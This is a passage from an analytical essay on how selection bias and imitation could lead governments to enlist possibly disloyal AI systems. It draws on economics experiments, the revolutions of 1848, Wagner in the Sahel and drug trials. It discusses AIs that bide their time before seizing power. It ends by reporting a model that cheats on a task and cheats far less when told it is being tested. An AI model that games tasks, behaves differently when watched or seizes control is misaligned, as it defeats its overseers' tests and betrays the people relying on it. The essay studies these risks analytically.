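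In Jehiel's example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. A lucrative business is equally likely to look good or medium to an investor, and a poor one is equally likely to look medium or bad. Different investors notice different things, so the same business can look good to one and medium to another. A business that looks medium is equally likely to be lucrative or poor, and Jehiel sets the cost of opening a business high enough that one that looks medium isn't worth the risk.

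The model starts with 100 lucrative businesses and 100 poor ones. Rational investors open only those that look good to them, which are 50 of the lucrative ones and none of the poor ones. A less sophisticated investor then examines those 50, and about 25 look medium. Because all of these are making money, this investor concludes that medium-looking businesses are safe, although half of all medium-looking businesses are poor.

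If all the investors were unsophisticated and opened every business that looked good or medium, they would be running 100 lucrative businesses and 50 poor ones. Among those that looked medium to a new investor, about 50 would be lucrative and 25 poor. The apparent success rate would be 67 per cent, which is still too high but closer to the truth than the 100 per cent seen among businesses that rational investors had chosen. Jehiel proves more generally that a larger share of rational investors makes the others more overoptimistic.

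Governments that vet their AIs well could have the same effect. Suppose a few reject most of the systems they examine and use only the best. A government in crisis sees that every AI in use is performing well, and some of them look no better to it than the one it has been offered. It doesn't see the systems the careful governments rejected, or the tests those systems failed.

The model does not justify careless vetting, because rational investors do well themselves, and when enough investors are rational, a further increase in their share always helps investors as a whole. The bias also depends on investors having different impressions of the same project, and it would disappear if everyone noticed the same things. Jehiel's rational investors have useful information about quality, whereas even a careful government may be unable to tell a loyal AI from a patient disloyal one.

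### Copying what seems to work

The simulated scientists in Louis and Dubova's *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) copy whatever seems to be doing best, whereas the factions in Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model reason correctly from the cases they know. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. Each scientist collects data, fits a small neural network to it as a theory, and sometimes copies parts of other scientists' theories. The scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, but Louis and Dubova also compared each theory with the simulated world.

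The theories seemed better than they were even when the scientists never copied one another, partly because the networks fitted quirks of the data. The gap was larger in communities that strongly preferred to copy apparently successful theories, and it grew with the complexity of the problem. Louis and Dubova then had a computer search for the social habits and theory sizes that made theories seem most successful. Compared with randomly chosen settings, the final ones ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

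Copying also improved the worst theories, but it harmed the best and left the average almost unchanged. Louis and Dubova conclude that copying suits problems in which avoiding failure matters more than finding an excellent solution. Enlistment is surely such a problem, since avoiding disaster matters more than finding the best possible quartermaster.

That would be reassuring if the worst AIs looked bad early on. The simulated scientists abandon the worst theories because those theories fit the available data poorly. Factions could weed out clumsy AIs in the same way, but they might copy an enlistment of a patient, disloyal AI because that AI had served so well. Simulated scientists fitting networks to numbers are also very different from ministers in a war, and Louis and Dubova warn that the results may not apply to real science.

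### Herds that refuse a good option

People who learn from one another can become too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how a group can settle by mistake on either adopting or rejecting something. In the basic model of a cascade, people choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence or results.

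Suppose ministers decide in turn whether to enlist an AI, each with an intelligence report that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first minister has an unfavourable report and refuses. The second also refuses. The third has a favourable report, but infers that the first two probably had unfavourable ones, and refuses too. From then on, every minister refuses regardless of their own report, so their refusals give later ministers no new information.

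If each report is accurate with probability *p*, the group settles on the right choice with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)), which is 75 per cent when the reports are 70 per cent accurate. Even if the AI would be safe and useful, everyone has a 25 per cent chance of ending up refusing it. Pooling all the reports would eventually give the right answer almost every time, so the group doesn't use most of the available information.

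These herds are fragile. The ministers know the choices they are copying rest on little evidence, so one new public report can change their minds. A boom in Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model can become much harder to reverse, because every known success adds to the factions' confidence. Once successes lead by ten, later failures must outnumber later successes by twelve to end the practice.

If onlookers can see enlistments but not refusals, the error becomes more one-sided. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people see only how many others have adopted something, not how many had the chance. A herd can then form only around adoption, and in a large population it forms whether adoption is wise or not. If people have some idea of how many others have already decided, they can infer that many refused, so herds can form around refusal again. Secret enlistments complicate this,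 since onlookers may miss adoptions too.

### When copying helps

Copying can even make a herd more trustworthy. In *Informative Imitation*, Antić and Pei (2026) study people who each choose between a safe action and a risky one after seeing how many of the last few people took the risk. Some of them know whether the risky action is profitable. Others always take it because it has little downside for them. The rest are uninformed and cautious, and copy only if everyone they can see took the risk.

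The copiers usually strengthen the evidence. Copying makes runs of risk-taking longer, so a person who sees the last few choices is more likely to be seeing part of a long run. Long runs contain more decisions by informed people, who would probably have ended the run if the action were unprofitable.

The effect can be small. Suppose half the people are informed, half are cautious, and each person sees the last two choices. If cautious, uninformed people never copy, two risky choices in a row are 2.25 times as likely when the action is profitable as when it isn't. If they always copy, the ratio is 2.5. With even odds beforehand, the chance that the action is profitable after two risky choices is 69 per cent in the first case and 71 per cent in the second.

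*Learning Through Imitation* (2026), an experiment, also found that people benefited from being able to copy when all information was public. These results count against treating imitation itself as the problem. But Antić and Pei's result requires some people to know whether the risky action is worthwhile, and perhaps nobody knows that about enlisting an untrusted AI.

Antić and Pei also identify conditions that reverse the result. Suppose people don't think of the risky action until they see someone else take it or learn its value for themselves. Copying then makes herds less informative when most people would take the risk anyway and very few are informed. Desperate governments that have just heard about the first enlistment seem to be in much the same situation.

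### Rivals change the payoffs

The assumption in these models that fits enlistment worst is probably that one faction's choice doesn't affect another's payoff. In Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model, refusing always has a payoff of 0, but a government whose enemy has just enlisted an AI may be much worse off for refusing.

Suppose refusing lowers a faction's payoff by 0.2 once rivals have AIs. With the original payoffs and β at 3, factions would keep enlisting AIs until known failures outnumbered known successes by four, and the chance of a bad practice lasting forever would rise from 40 to 63 per cent. If the loss from refusing were more than 0.25, a faction would enlist an AI even if it was sure the practice was bad, much like the local rulers in Alexander's colonial comparison.

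Competition could also end a boom. Hirshleifer and Plotkin note that when companies' projects compete, each adoption lowers the profits of later ones, and the disappointing results eventually discourage further adoption. An AI that surprises an enemy in the first war may give little advantage in the tenth, when both sides have one. If the AI's advantage shrinks faster than the disadvantage of refusing grows, enlistment will become less attractive as it spreads.

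However, competition can make each adoption more persuasive. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) considers people who earn less from an action the more others have taken it. Someone who takes it anyway must have a good reason, so onlookers learn more from that choice and may be more likely to copy it. A government that enlists an AI after its rivals have learned to counter one might therefore look especially well informed, even if it acted only out of desperation.

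The model also treats each outcome as independent evidence about a practice of fixed quality, which would be wrong if several governments used copies of one AI or if newer systems differed from those in the record. Real factions don't decide in a set order, and those in the worst trouble are likely to enlist an AI first, so the early cases would come from the factions with the most to gain and the least time to check what they were getting.

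## Evidence that people copy visible successes

In the model of a spreading practice, factions treat the enlistments they hear about as the only ones. Economists have tested that assumption on students and paid volunteers, who made small bets after seeing a selected set of results. Nobody has run such a test on leaders in a crisis. The nearest substitutes are waves of imitation among political actors, such as the revolutions of 1848 and the hiring of Russian fighters by African governments since 2018. The stakes in those cases were as high as in any enlistment, but it is much harder to tell why people acted as they did than it is in an experiment.

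### Averaging what is on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, but left out some or all of those on the opposite side. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

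In one round, most participants guessed high and ended up seeing 150, 110, 130 and 70. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so their expected average was 70, and the best estimate for all six was 100. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 115. The median answer was 110, compared with 100 in a control group of 38 people who also saw a typical value in place of each missing number.

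Over eight rounds, the answers of the 74 people in the main group averaged about halfway between the right answer and the answer that ignores the missing numbers. Few individuals consistently answered halfway, though. In three versions of the experiment with 224 people in all, about a third answered roughly correctly, while many of the others ignored the missing numbers completely.

Most participants could have done the calculation. When Enke asked directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 per cent got it right. Participants who made the mistake apparently didn't think of the missing numbers. People made the same mistake when the computer left numbers out at random, so that there was no bias to correct.

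A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the error by about half. Six practice rounds, with the right answer given after each, did not help. Harder arithmetic made people worse at allowing for the missing numbers, even when every missing number was 70 and they only had to remember that those numbers existed. In an earlier version, participants who saw that others had reached different answers mostly kept their own.

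A minister in a besieged capital has far more to distract him than difficult arithmetic. He also has less help, because nobody will tell him which attempts to enlist an AI are missing from the examples he sees, or why.

### Learning from other people's investments

In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested Jehiel's theory that people become too optimistic when they see only the projects others thought worth trying. In their laboratory game, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. An investor saw one of the dice and decided whether to pay €1 for the chance of €3.40. Someone who worked out the odds would invest only on a 9 or a 10, or one-fifth of the time.

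Participants could also look up how earlier projects had turned out. In the main version, they saw only projects in which other members of their group had invested after looking at a different die. Those projects did well partly because the other investors had seen a high number on that die. A participant who ignored this would think a 6 was good enough to invest.

The experiment had 192 participants, 48 in each version. The table gives the share of die values on which they chose to invest in the last five of 20 rounds.

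| Past projects that participants could see | Share on which they invested |
|---|---|
| All of them | 28% |
| Only those that others had invested in | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others was a computer that picked only winners | 42% |
| Only those that others had invested in after seeing the same die | 29% |

The participants knew exactly how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the past results. When the researchers withheld those rules, people invested even more. The third row supports Jehiel's prediction that skilled investors make others more overoptimistic.

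Some people may invest too often because they enjoy gambling, not because they misjudge the odds. To separate these explanations, Barron and colleagues ran a simpler online experiment with 1,000 people, who also chose among lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries used the true odds of the dice game, and another used the odds that the selected results seemed to show. In the main version, about 80 per cent of 202 people played the dice game as if they at least partly believed the misleading odds. Only 3 per cent made the same choices in the dice game as in the lotteries with the true odds, and another 3.5 per cent chose more cautiously in the dice game.

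People also invested too much when they saw no past results, so selection neglect may not explain all of the overinvestment. But in a version with a lower target, where people without past results came closer to the right choices, 79 per cent of those who saw the selected results still followed them at least partly.

Using two dice instead of three moved the average participant about a third of the way towards the right choices. Leading questions about the missing projects made no difference, and neither did a table showing how many projects earlier investors had taken on. These two failures seem to conflict with the success of Enke's hint. A likely reason for the difference is that Enke's participants could fix their answer by adding a few 70s, whereas the dice game needs a harder calculation.

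Expertise may not protect people either. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer in which both professional and novice investors did not account for fund companies advertising only their best funds.

In the experiments, the share of people who correct for missing cases ranges from about a third to almost none. Even a third might not be enough to stop a bad practice. In the earlier example, where successes were three times as easy to see as failures, a bad practice had a 40 per cent chance of lasting forever. If a third of factions recognise the bias and refuse to enlist an AI, their refusals add nothing to the record, so the others keep seeing the same misleading results. Enlistment then spreads a third more slowly but still has a 40 per cent chance of lasting forever.

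### The top of the list

People can be misled even when they can see the failures, if the successes come first. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, studied websites where small investors can copy another user's trades with one click. They gave 176 students a choice of four assets, from completely safe to very risky. The riskiest could rise by 10 per cent in a period, but it had a 4 per cent chance each period of crashing to half its starting price. Anyone who held it for all 40 periods had about an 80 per cent chance of a crash.

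All the students chose an asset twice. Before the second choice, 48 of them saw a list of 80 earlier players, ranked by profit, with the asset each had picked. Another 48 saw the same list and could also copy someone on it. Of the 80 who saw no list, 32.5 per cent chose the riskiest asset the second time, compared with 48 per cent of those who only saw the list and 65 per cent of those who could also copy (including those who copied a player who had picked that asset). Judging by their choices in an earlier lottery, only one of the 48 students who could copy liked risk enough to want the riskiest asset.

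Of the 48 people who were able to copy other players, 17 used the copy button, and 12 of those copied the player at the top. The list included players who had lost money, but 29 per cent of the 48 never looked past the first five names. People who had been more cautious in the lottery were more likely to copy someone. This is worrying for enlistment because it suggests that a visible winner can draw in people who would otherwise avoid the risk. The group was small, though, so the result needs confirming.

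In the second round, the top player unexpectedly switched to a much safer asset and made a good profit, so the copiers did well and the group that could copy had the highest average earnings. An observer who judged copying by this result would have recommended it.

Biased examples may sway people even when they know the examples are biased. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports a large experiment in which people looked at successful companies and then bet on a new one. Some saw only companies founded by college dropouts, and others saw only companies founded by graduates. Those who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but most were still fairly confident in their bets, and many wrote down reasons why such founders succeed. A cabinet could just as easily come up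 with reasons why the AI won the war.

### People who copy too little

In many other experiments, people copy less than they should. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) describes a consistent finding that participants rely too much on trying things for themselves, even when copying would earn them more. The study used a crop-choosing game with 240 British adults to test whether people avoid copying because it feels riskier, and its title indicates that this is probably not the reason.

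People also adjust how much they copy. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, participants searched for rewards in a virtual landscape where they could watch one another. When the rewards were scattered at random, so that a neighbour's success didn't help predict where other rewards were, participants followed successful neighbours much less, though they didn't stop completely.

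These results count against the idea that people will copy any winner they see. But they come from a game about crops, where people can explore freely because a bad harvest costs only a few pence. A government can't enlist an AI repeatedly to see what happens, so it has to rely more on other people's experience.

### The spring of 1848

In February 1848 crowds in Paris brought down King Louis-Philippe in three days. Within a month people had risen in Vienna, Berlin, Milan, Venice and many of the smaller German states. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues in *The Diffusion of Revolution* (2009) and *Making Waves* (2014) that these people hastily concluded that if such a powerful king could fall so easily, their own ruler could too. Few of them considered whether their ruler had the same weaknesses.

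Weyland explains this by two mental shortcuts that psychologists had already found in experiments. People give too much weight to vivid events that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). They also judge by resemblance, so they read too much into a few cases that look like their own (the representativeness heuristic). Paris was a single case, but it was spectacular and widely discussed.

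At first the imitators seemed right. Metternich, who had dominated Austrian policy for decades, resigned on 13 March 1848, and the king of Prussia promised a constitution within days. But most armies had stayed loyal to their rulers. Austrian troops retook Vienna in October, Prussian troops occupied Berlin in November, and Austria defeated Hungary with Russian help in August 1849. The French republic lasted less than four years before its president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, overthrew it. Some gains survived, including the end of feudal dues in Austria and new constitutions in Denmark and Piedmont. Even so, an observer in April 1848 would have thought revolution far more likely to work than an observer in the autumn of 1849 would have.

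Hunger is the main rival explanation. Harvests failed across much of Europe from 1845 to 1847, and an industrial slump followed. Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer compared 27 countries in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (2001) and concluded that immediate economic misery and the fear of it were the main triggers of the revolutions. People in Palermo also revolted in January 1848, before there was any success in Paris to copy.

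Economic distress helps explain which places were ready to revolt, but it doesn't easily explain when they revolted. Food prices had been falling since the better harvest of 1847, yet people in dozens of cities revolted within weeks of hearing the news from Paris. Hunger and imitation probably both mattered, but it's hard to say how much of the wave each caused.

Weyland also finds that imitation became slower and more successful in later waves. He attributes this to the growth of parties and unions, whose leaders had better information than street crowds and could tell their followers to wait. A government has ministers and intelligence officers, so on this account it should make fewer mistakes than the crowds of 1848. That advantage would shrink if a few frightened people had to decide in secret within a week.

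### Russian fighters in the Sahel

The Wagner Group was a Russian private army with close ties to the state, run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Governments that hired it were letting in armed foreigners who were loyal first to someone else, as Tlaxcala and Wu Sangui had done. Wagner began working in the Central African Republic in 2018, when rebels held most of the country. When rebels attacked the capital, Bangui, in January 2021, Wagner, government and Rwandan troops drove them off and retook most of the main towns over the following months.

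Many people heard about this victory. *Tourist*, a Russian action film that glorified Wagner's part in it, premiered in Bangui's stadium in May 2021. Wagner's failure in Mozambique attracted less attention. Wagner arrived there in September 2019 to fight Islamist insurgents, lost men in ambushes and largely withdrew within months. Another Russian film, *Granit*, later portrayed that campaign as heroic.

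Mali's military government was negotiating with Wagner by September 2021, and the first of about 1,000 fighters arrived in December. The recent gains in the Central African Republic were easy to see. Some of the harm was visible too, since United Nations experts had already reported killings and other abuses by the Russians there. It was harder to see how dependent the Central African government had become on Wagner, which guarded the president and was linked to companies mining the country's gold.

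The difference between early and late information was especially large in Mali. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters spent several days in the village of Moura. The army quickly announced that it had killed 203 militants. More than a year later, United Nations investigators reported that the soldiers and their allies had killed at least 500 people, most by summary execution. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, calculated in August 2022 that civilians were the target in 71 per cent of the violent events involving Wagner in Mali.

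Wagner's clearest success in Mali came in November 2023, when it helped the army capture Kidal, a northern town that had been outside government control for about a decade. Three weeks later, Niger's new military rulers signed a defence agreement with Russia. By then Prigozhin was dead, and the Russian defence ministry was replacing Wagner in much of Africa with its own force, the Africa Corps. About 100 Russians reached Burkina Faso in January 2024, and a similar number Niger in April. Wagner suffered its worst known defeat in Africa that July, when rebels killed dozens of its men near Tinzaouaten, in Mali's far north.

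The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, counted about 11,600 deaths linked to Islamist militants in the Sahel in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2020. This doesn't show that the Russians caused the increase. French troops left Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger during these years, and many of the deaths were in Burkina Faso, where there were few Russians or none.

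In June 2025 Wagner announced that it had completed its mission in Mali and was leaving, while the Africa Corps stayed. From September, militants linked to al-Qaeda attacked fuel convoys to the capital, Bamako, and in late October the government closed schools nationwide for two weeks because of the fuel shortage. At the end of 2025, Mali's military rulers were less secure against the insurgents than when they hired Wagner four years earlier, but they were still in power.

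### Imitation or shared trouble

Niger's agreement with Russia may not have been imitation, although it came soon after the capture of Kidal. The Associated Press reported that Niger's rulers had asked Wagner for help in August 2023, three months before Kidal fell. They had just taken power in a coup, and neighbouring states were threatening to invade and restore the president, so they may well have asked for Russian help even if Wagner had never won a battle in Mali.

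The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger could each have turned to Russia without learning anything from one another, because they were in similar positions. All three had come to power in coups, faced the same insurgents and had fallen out with France, and Russia was offering its services to all of them. In September 2021 Mali's prime minister, Choguel Maïga, told the United Nations that France was abandoning Mali in mid-flight by reducing its forces, so Mali had to look for other partners. He had an interest in blaming France, but the French cuts were real.

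The coup leaders who hired Wagner may also have known the risks. Coup leaders want protection from other soldiers as well as from insurgents, and a foreign guard with no loyalty to local officers can provide it. Wagner's record looked good on that measure, because the presidents it protected stayed in office. A leader who wanted to survive the year could have read the evidence correctly and still made a bargain that was bad for the country.

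Pressure can make people take risks even when there is no success to copy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 340 people played a simplified game about racing to develop AI, and falling behind made them more likely to make unsafe choices. The game was far simpler than a war, but the result suggests the same motive as gambling for resurrection.

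How quickly a technology spreads gives some indication of why it spreads. Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a new technology. When firms copied neighbours that were doing better than they were, adoption could take off suddenly. When each firm had a small, fixed chance of adopting independently, adoption never took off, and took a median of 83 periods to rise from 10 to 50 per cent. Firms that copied whatever was most common among their neighbours hardly adopted at all.

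By this standard 1848 looks like imitation, while the Sahel governments, which hired Russians one by one over several years, look more like independent buyers. But the simulation didn't include a sudden shock that hits everyone at once, which could also cause a burst of adoption. A war between great powers could push ten governments to enlist AIs in the same month, and outsiders might mistake this for imitation.

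A better test is whether actors in similar trouble behave differently when they have heard different news. The revolutions of 1848 offer partial support, since the hardship had lasted for years and the risings followed the news. For the Sahel, the most useful comparison is Mozambique, which had seen Wagner fail at first hand and invited Rwandan troops instead in 2021. That is what one would expect if governments respond to the failures they know about, but it is only one case, and Rwanda's willingness to send a large force may also help explain the choice.

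### Learning from other people's failures

Several studies of companies and professionals support that view. Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner found in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* (2007) that American banks became more likely to survive as they had more chances to learn from other banks that had failed or nearly failed. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations launching rockets improved more after failures than after successes, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer.

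*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino, followed 71 heart surgeons through about 6,500 operations. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. This is hard to reconcile with a general human tendency to notice only other people's successes.

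Trouble can even make organisations more attentive to the experience of others. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) found that American freight railways learned mainly from their own train accidents when their accident rates were close to target, but learned more from other railways' accidents when their rates were much better or much worse. A government that is losing a war might likewise look harder at what has happened elsewhere, if it has time.

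All these people had failures to study. American railways must report serious accidents to a federal regulator, bank closures are public, and anyone watching can see a rocket explode. The surgeons worked alongside the colleagues whose patients died. All of them also had many chances to improve, whereas a government may decide only once whether to enlist an AI.

The studies therefore suggest that people take visible failures into account. The experiments by Enke and by Barron and colleagues suggest that people overlook failures they can't see, and a secret enlistment that goes wrong is easy to overlook in this way. The most useful case for other governments might be a near-failure, in which a faction almost lost control of its AI but survived and was willing to admit and explain what had happened.

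## What evidence would correct the picture

People seem to learn from other people's failures when they can see them, so better evidence could change what onlookers decide. The record leaves out hidden failures, late harms and what an AI intends to do. Each gap needs its own kind of evidence, and nobody has gathered any of it for enlistments. The methods below come from statistics, medicine and audits of current AI models, and the numbers applied to enlistment are invented.

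### Counting the hidden failures

In the illustration with 200 enlistments, onlookers heard of 117 early wins and 21 failures. If they know that they hear of 90 per cent of wins and 30 per cent of failures, they can divide each count by its reporting rate. That gives 117 / 0.9 = 130 wins and 21 / 0.3 = 70 failures, so the early success rate is 65 per cent instead of the apparent 85. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and here it counts each known failure as about 3.3 failures and each known win as about 1.1 wins.

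The estimated success rate depends heavily on the share of failures that are reported, which onlookers are unlikely to know. If they assumed that 60 per cent of failures were reported, they would infer 35 failures and a success rate of 79 per cent. If they assumed 10 per cent, they would infer 210 failures and a success rate of 38 per cent.

Comparing two independent searches can provide an estimate of the share of failures that each one missed. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose journalists know of the 21 failed enlistments, and an intelligence agency finds 20, six of which are also on the journalists' list. The journalists found 30 per cent of the agency's cases, so their 21 failures are probably about 30 per cent of the total, which would be 70. The method underestimates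 the total if both searches tend to find the same spectacular disasters. If 12 cases were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 35.

An onlooker who knows that there have been 200 enlistments, but not how many failures are hidden, can still set limits on the success rate. It would be 58.5 per cent (117 of 200) if all 62 unknown outcomes were failures, and 89.5 per cent (179 of 200) if they were all successes. If successes are assumed to be at least as likely to become known as failures, the upper limit falls to 85 per cent, the rate among the 138 known outcomes.

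Weighting works badly when there are few cases. With only 20 enlistments and seven failures, there would be an 8 per cent chance that onlookers had heard of none of the failures. Multiplying the known failures by 3.3 would then give an estimate of zero.

### Learning from silence

*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* uses a mathematical model to show how much a perfectly rational learner could recover from a biased record. In the model, people choose in turn, each with some private information, and see only some of the earlier choices. The chance of seeing an earlier choice depends on what was chosen.

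Observers who know how likely enlistments and refusals are to become public can learn from hearing nothing. Suppose enlistments always become public and refusals never do. Because there are only two options, a minister who knows that a neighbouring government faced the choice and has heard nothing can conclude that it refused.

The model gives an exact condition for this to work. For each earlier person, let *m* be the probability of seeing their choice if they made the more visible of the two. Multiplying the values of (1 − *m*) for everyone after some fixed point in the line gives the chance of seeing none of those people even if each had made the more visible choice. People eventually almost always choose correctly if and only if this chance shrinks towards zero as the line grows, wherever the starting point. The proof assumes that private information is occasionally almost conclusive,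 which rules out the herds that form when everyone ignores their own evidence.

People who see only totals can also correct them, as with the 117 wins and 21 failures, as long as the reporting rates are the same for everyone. If a share *p* of *n* cases are failures and each failure has a probability *q* of becoming known, the estimated share has a variance of *p*(1 − *q*)/(*nq*). The typical error is about 6 percentage points for the 200 enlistments. With 20 enlistments it would be about 20 points, too large for the estimate to be much use to a minister.

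Knowing the reporting rates approximately may not be enough. For any size of error, however small, the paper constructs an example in which an error of that size prevents learning forever. People in this example believe that silence proves an earlier person chose the first option, but someone who chose the second occasionally goes unseen. Each time that happens, the next person draws the wrong conclusion, and the chance of it happening doesn't approach zero over time.

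This shows that some tiny errors are fatal, but most may be harmless. The model also concerns missing choices, whereas onlookers are mainly missing outcomes, though they could easily make the same mistake with those. A minister who is sure that any failed enlistment would have made the news will count every unreported one as a success. Allowing for some hidden failures would be safer, even if they seem unlikely.

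### Following cases to the same age

Reweighting can't reveal late harms, because it only changes how much observed cases count. If no enlistment is two years old, nobody has seen a faction lose control in its second year, so there are no such cases to reweight.

Comparing enlistments at the same age would correct these biases. Suppose 400 factions had early wins at least six months ago. The table follows those that still controlled their own affairs at the start of each period and have had time to complete it.

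| Time since the early win | Factions followed | Lost control | Share that kept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 months | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| 6 to 12 months | 150 | 30 | 80% |
| 12 to 24 months | 40 | 16 | 60% |

A faction's chance of keeping control for two years is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46 per cent. If we simply count the 66 of 400 factions that have lost control, 83.5 per cent of early wins appear to turn out well. That figure is too high because most of the factions haven't reached the dangerous second year.

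This method uses what young cases have shown so far without treating them as finished. It assumes they will develop as older cases did, which may be wrong if the AIs have changed. The results would also be biased if factions that were losing control stopped answering questions, so the researchers would have to trace the ones that did. The table has no information about the third year.

### Two lessons from medicine

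Doctors have also been misled by treatments that quickly improved something they could measure. In the 1980s they knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors tried three drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 75 per cent of them. Only those patients entered the main trial, which assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63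 of 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

The drugs had worked for every patient in the main trial, by the measure doctors could see. A doctor who gave them to 100 such patients would have seen about eight deaths in ten months, which is not surprising after a heart attack. The doctor could not have known that the drugs caused about five of those deaths. Comparison with the placebo group revealed the harm. Milder problems gave little warning, since patients on the drugs had no more fainting or non-fatal heart attacks than patients on placebo.

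Fuel deliveries after an enlistment, like the extra heartbeats, are easy to count but are not what matters most. Researchers would have to measure directly whether the government still controlled its own affairs. They would also have to avoid applying the result to kinds of cases they had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors later applied the trial's warning to many kinds of heart patient the trial had never studied.

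Early judgements can also be wrong through luck alone. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) took 91 trials that researchers had stopped early because a treatment seemed to be working, and compared them with 424 trials of the same questions that hadn't been stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment really cut the risk of a bad outcome by 20 per cent, a stopped trial would typically show a cut of 43 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.71 is about 0.57. A useless treatment would seem to cut the risk by 29 per cent. The differences were largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events.

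The statisticians Berry, Carlin and Connor objected to the comparison in a letter because it sorted the trials by their own results, since a trial stops early only if the treatment is doing very well. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that leaving the stopped trials out of an average would itself create a bias. In their reply, Bassler and colleagues noted that the stopped trials still looked too favourable when compared with all the trials together, though the ratio was then a milder 0.85.

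The critics seem to be right about averages, and they accepted that a trial stopped after a striking success tends to exaggerate that success. Onlookers often see an AI's enlistment in a similar way, because they hear about it only when it goes spectacularly well and stop watching once the immediate crisis ends. They should expect the next enlistment to do worse, even if nobody has hidden anything and no harm emerges later. Averaging over every enlistment, including the unremarkable ones, would correct for much of this luck.

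### What would have happened without the AI

To find out whether an AI caused a faction's recovery, researchers would compare factions that enlisted one with similar factions that didn't. Suppose 20 of 50 factions that enlisted an AI recover, and so do 15 of 50 similar factions that didn't. The AI then probably caused about five of the 20 recoveries.

The heart trial assigned patients at random, but factions choose whether to enlist an AI. Those that do may be the most desperate, which would make the AI look worse than it is. Or they may have good engineers and reliable electricity, which would help them recover even without one. Researchers can match factions by army size or territory held, but not easily by morale or a foreign ally's secret promises. There may also be only a handful of wars to compare, and one side's AI affects the other side's chances.

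Secrecy distorts the comparison even more. Suppose 15 of the 30 failed enlistments in this example stay secret, and researchers count those factions as having refused. They would find that 20 of 35 enlisting factions recovered (57 per cent), compared with 15 of 65 others (23 per cent), an apparent advantage of 34 percentage points when the true one is 10.

A government could run a much better test inside its own territory. If it can connect only a few depots to the AI each week, it can choose them by lot and compare their deliveries with those of the depots still waiting. This would show fairly reliably whether the AI moves fuel better than people do, but not what happens once the AI runs all the depots.

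The comparison should also cover what became of the factions that refused, since dependence on an AI could still be better than being conquered.

### Twenty clean records

If 20 governments have enlisted AIs and none has been betrayed, the true rate of betrayal could still be fairly high. At a rate of 15 per cent, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no betrayals in 20 independent cases.

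Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95 per cent upper limit on the betrayal rate after *n* cases with no betrayals is roughly 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 cases, the rule gives 15 per cent, and the exact limit is 13.9 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 cases with no betrayals. The limit also applies only to the period observed, so watching 20 governments for six months provides no limit for the second year.

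The rule assumes that each case is a separate trial with the same chance of betrayal. If all 20 governments use copies of one model, there may be only one trial, and the exact upper limit on the chance of betrayal is then 95 per cent.

An AI that waits for the right moment undermines the rule more thoroughly. The relevant cases are those in which an AI could have seized power and didn't. If only two of the 20 AIs ever had that chance, the upper limit is 78 per cent.

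Researchers can create such opportunities by giving a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unseen, but this works only if the model does not recognise the test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

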